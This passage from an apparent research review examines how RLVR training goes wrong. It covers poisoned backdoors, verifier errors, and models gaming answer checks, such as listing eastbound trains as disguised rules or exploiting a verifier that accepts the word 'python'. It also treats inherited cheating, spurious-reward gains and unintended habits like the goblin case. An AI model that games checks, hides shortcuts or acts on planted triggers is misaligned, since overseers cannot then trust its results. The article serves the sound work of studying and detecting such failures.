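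Independence is plausible for ordinary arithmetic problems, but the poisoned questions in *Backdoors in RLVR* are designed to violate it. Cho and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on the change for such cases, but it isn't much help. They used a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the theoretical optimum keeps almost only successful paths. If each path either always succeeds or always fails, the limit then exceeds 100 percentage points for any question the starting model solves less than half the time.

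### Does the reasoning improve along with the answers?

An answer check also does not evaluate the reasoning. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. With enough attempts, models trained without RLVR often catch up with models trained with it, so some researchers argue that RLVR only increases how often a model produces solutions it could already find.

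*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replies that Pass@K counts lucky answers, and uses a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 checked each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, stayed ahead of the original model on this measure even at 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a fifth benchmark, which contains many physics problems.

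Their explanation is a short theorem. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$, and a share $p_c$ of completions reason soundly. In a large group, the average advantage of a sound completion is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

which is positive, and that of a flawed one is negative. If 40% of completions are sound, and sound and flawed ones succeed 90% and 30% of the time, the averages are about +0.72 and −0.48. Training therefore favours sound reasoning without ever examining it.

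Two completions with the same answer still get the same reward. In this example, a third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning, and each of those completions gets an advantage of +0.92, the same as a sound one. Once nearly all the answers are right, the advantages shrink towards zero and the remaining flaws stay. Wen and colleagues saw this when they repeated the DAPO training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

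The paper concedes that the theorem's assumption can fail, in which case training would reinforce bad reasoning. It applies the same argument to length. If long chains of thought succeed more often than short ones, training makes the model's chains longer, even though no part of the reward depends on length. Tu and colleagues found that model judges tend to accept more from a stronger writer, so some of the trained model's measured lead could reflect more convincing prose.

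### Lists in place of rules

A model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. A common verifier checks that the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, but the list doesn't explain why they go east and would not apply to a new train.

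To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues score each output a second time, on a copy of the puzzle with new names for the trains and cars. Colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The test needs only the output, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

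On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano produced 368 shortcuts, including 184 on the 250 hardest. GPT-5 produced 4, and OLMo-3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, produced 13. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 83 at the highest. Some shortcuts were lists disguised as rules that applied to any train containing one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal the shortcut, but a model asked for a rule might write its list in that form to follow the instructions.

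Eight models that were apparently trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but the comparison can't establish this. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, one small model produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR produced none.

The paper's training experiment is stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed puzzles. With the ordinary check, the rewarded score and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the rewarded score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With renamed puzzles as the reward, almost no gap appeared. Renaming takes very little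 work, though it only catches shortcuts that depend on names.

### A reward for format alone

One small experiment tested the two usual parts of the verifier separately. A researcher trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 100 GSM8K problems for 100 steps, with three different rewards. Accuracy here is the share of outputs whose last number was the right answer.

| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
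|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right answer anywhere in the output | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, with more weight on the answer | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format reward, the model learned to use the answer tags almost perfectly within 20 steps and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. One possible reason is that outputs were limited to 512 tokens, so a model that works through a problem may run out of space before it closes the tags. Skipping the working would then make the full reward more likely, and accuracy would be negatively correlated with the reward.

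The second row shows the reverse effect: the tags nearly disappeared when the reward checked only the answer. Each result comes from a single run with 50 test problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall from 0.228 to 0.025 is too large to dismiss easily. The combined reward avoided both losses, though a rising reward curve would have looked healthy in all three runs.

### How often verifiers err, and when it matters

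Verifiers also make mistakes on the part they do check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they reject about 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of notation. They reject roughly half of the right answers to general science questions. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Tests for computer programs tend to make the opposite error and accept faulty code. Model judges also tend to accept wrong responses, and one would approve a response that consisted only of a colon.

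The frequency of errors matters less than whether the model can learn to cause them. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong answer passes and $\rho^-$ the chance that a right one fails. If nothing else affects the errors, the formula that Gupta and Joshi give for the expected reward implies that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, \tilde r) = (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, r)$$

where $r$ is the correct reward and $\tilde r$ the one the verifier gives. If 10% of wrong answers pass and 20% of right ones fail, every covariance shrinks to 70% of its proper size. Training slows down but keeps its direction. In one study in the review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance is not universal.

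An error linked to a habit is different because it adds its own covariance. In an arithmetic experiment in the same review, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The attack in *DecepChain* reversed the answer check deliberately, but a developer's mistake can do comparable damage if the model learns to exploit it.

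A model can also inherit the tendency to exploit a verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Nobody planted the behaviour, but the sequence resembles the experiments by Lai and colleagues, where clean training amplified a weak planted habit.

Some persistent errors do little harm. In a preregistered experiment for *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP, a public collection. One version of the reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 newer tests per task. Training with each version ran for 400 steps on each of five random seeds. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests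 failed the newer ones.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on other tasks. The statistical upper limit on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin fixed in advance. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow. The errors occurred in similar places in two other model families. Zhang inspected all 2,821 programs counted as wrongly rewarded and found that about half were faulty. Many of the rest failed because of defects in the newer tests.

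Training did reward the faulty programs. In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, the newer tests rejected every program that had passed, so all the positive advantage went to faulty programs. But the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training did not converge on any one of them. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 faulty programs were different.

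This may explain why the train puzzles turned out worse. Listing the eastbound trains works on every puzzle, so each group can push the model in the same direction. A weak test for one programming task usually rewards a mistake that is useless on the next. Accidental verifier errors therefore often lack the recurring link between behaviour and reward that an attacker needs. The experiment covers only small models and short training, so a stronger model might still find a trick that works across many tasks.

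Developers can find many of these weak tests beforehand. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and scored them with both sets of tests. The tasks where the results differed were largely the ones where wrong programs were later rewarded. On the tasks flagged this way, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were wrongly accepted, compared with 2.1% on the others.

### Why Qwen improves with random rewards

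Random rewards have raised the accuracy of Qwen models too. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and a reward for merely putting an answer in the required box raised it by 13.8, so rewarding format does not inevitably cause the collapse seen in the half-billion-parameter model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

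The training also made the Qwen model write code more often, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. Before training, the model included program code in its reasoning in about 65% of its solutions. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects commentary on the study, reports that spurious rewards raised this to over 90%. Solutions with code were also correct more often. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code use to GRPO's clipping rule, but this explanation remains contested.

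Data contamination is a rival explanation. If the test questions were in Qwen's training data, random rewards might help the model recall the answers rather than solve the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the questions published after its release.

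Training Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems with correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Part of the original improvement also came from the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math scored much lower with its official chat template, and training mostly recovered the accuracy it already had without the template.

Evidence from inside the model supports this account. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training Qwen with spurious rewards made it more confident of the answer but worse at predicting the prompt, which they used to measure how well it understood the question. They traced the recall of memorised solutions to a few middle layers.

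Memorised test questions probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't account for every gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports improvements in Llama and QwQ models too. In one experiment on an OLMo model, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The prompts contained no problem to remember, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

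This dispute matters for poisoning research because much of that research depends on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Blagoev and colleagues tested their shared-training attacks only on Qwen, while Guo, Lai and Shen and their colleagues also tested other model families.

Contamination mainly weakens the claim that a poisoned model keeps its abilities. A Qwen model that remembers MATH-500 could score well on it even if poisoning had damaged its reasoning. Shen and colleagues use this benchmark, so the accuracy they report for Qwen without the trigger may partly measure memory. Memorised answers can't explain an album title in nearly every solution or thousands of requests to an unfamiliar server.

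A run with random rewards would be a useful control for behaviour that is already common. The rise in code use from 65% to over 90% would look like a successful attack if someone had been trying to plant that behaviour. Repeating the main attacks on models with different training data, and testing accuracy on new questions, would address both problems.

### Habits that spread without an answer check

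The clearest public case of an unintended habit in a commercial product involves a different kind of reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's engineers later found that 66.7% of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose, although Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

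The cause was a reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style. The engineers compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, much as GRPO compares completions within a group. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward scored the outputs with the words higher. Nobody had decided to reward goblins, but mentions of them correlated with what the reward measured.

The habit then spread beyond Nerdy. The reward applied only to samples with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI suggests that the problem grew because outputs containing the words went into later SFT data, where the next model learned to imitate them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned the creatures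 even more often.

The reward here was for style rather than a correct answer, so the case doesn't show that RLVR would have produced goblins. But it does show that a habit can appear outside the condition in which training rewarded it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Haiku, trained to contact a server only after a trigger, sometimes did so without one. Because the goblins returned through reused model outputs, a developer who finds a planted habit would also need to search any data the affected model wrote.

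Models can also take unintended actions, which can be more serious than odd wording. ROME, an Alibaba agent, opened an outside connection with no attacker involved. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes its training system, in which one component runs the model's commands in sandboxes and another uses the results for reinforcement learning. This one incident can't establish that the reward encouraged the connection, but it shows that an unexpected connection during training is not proof of poisoning.
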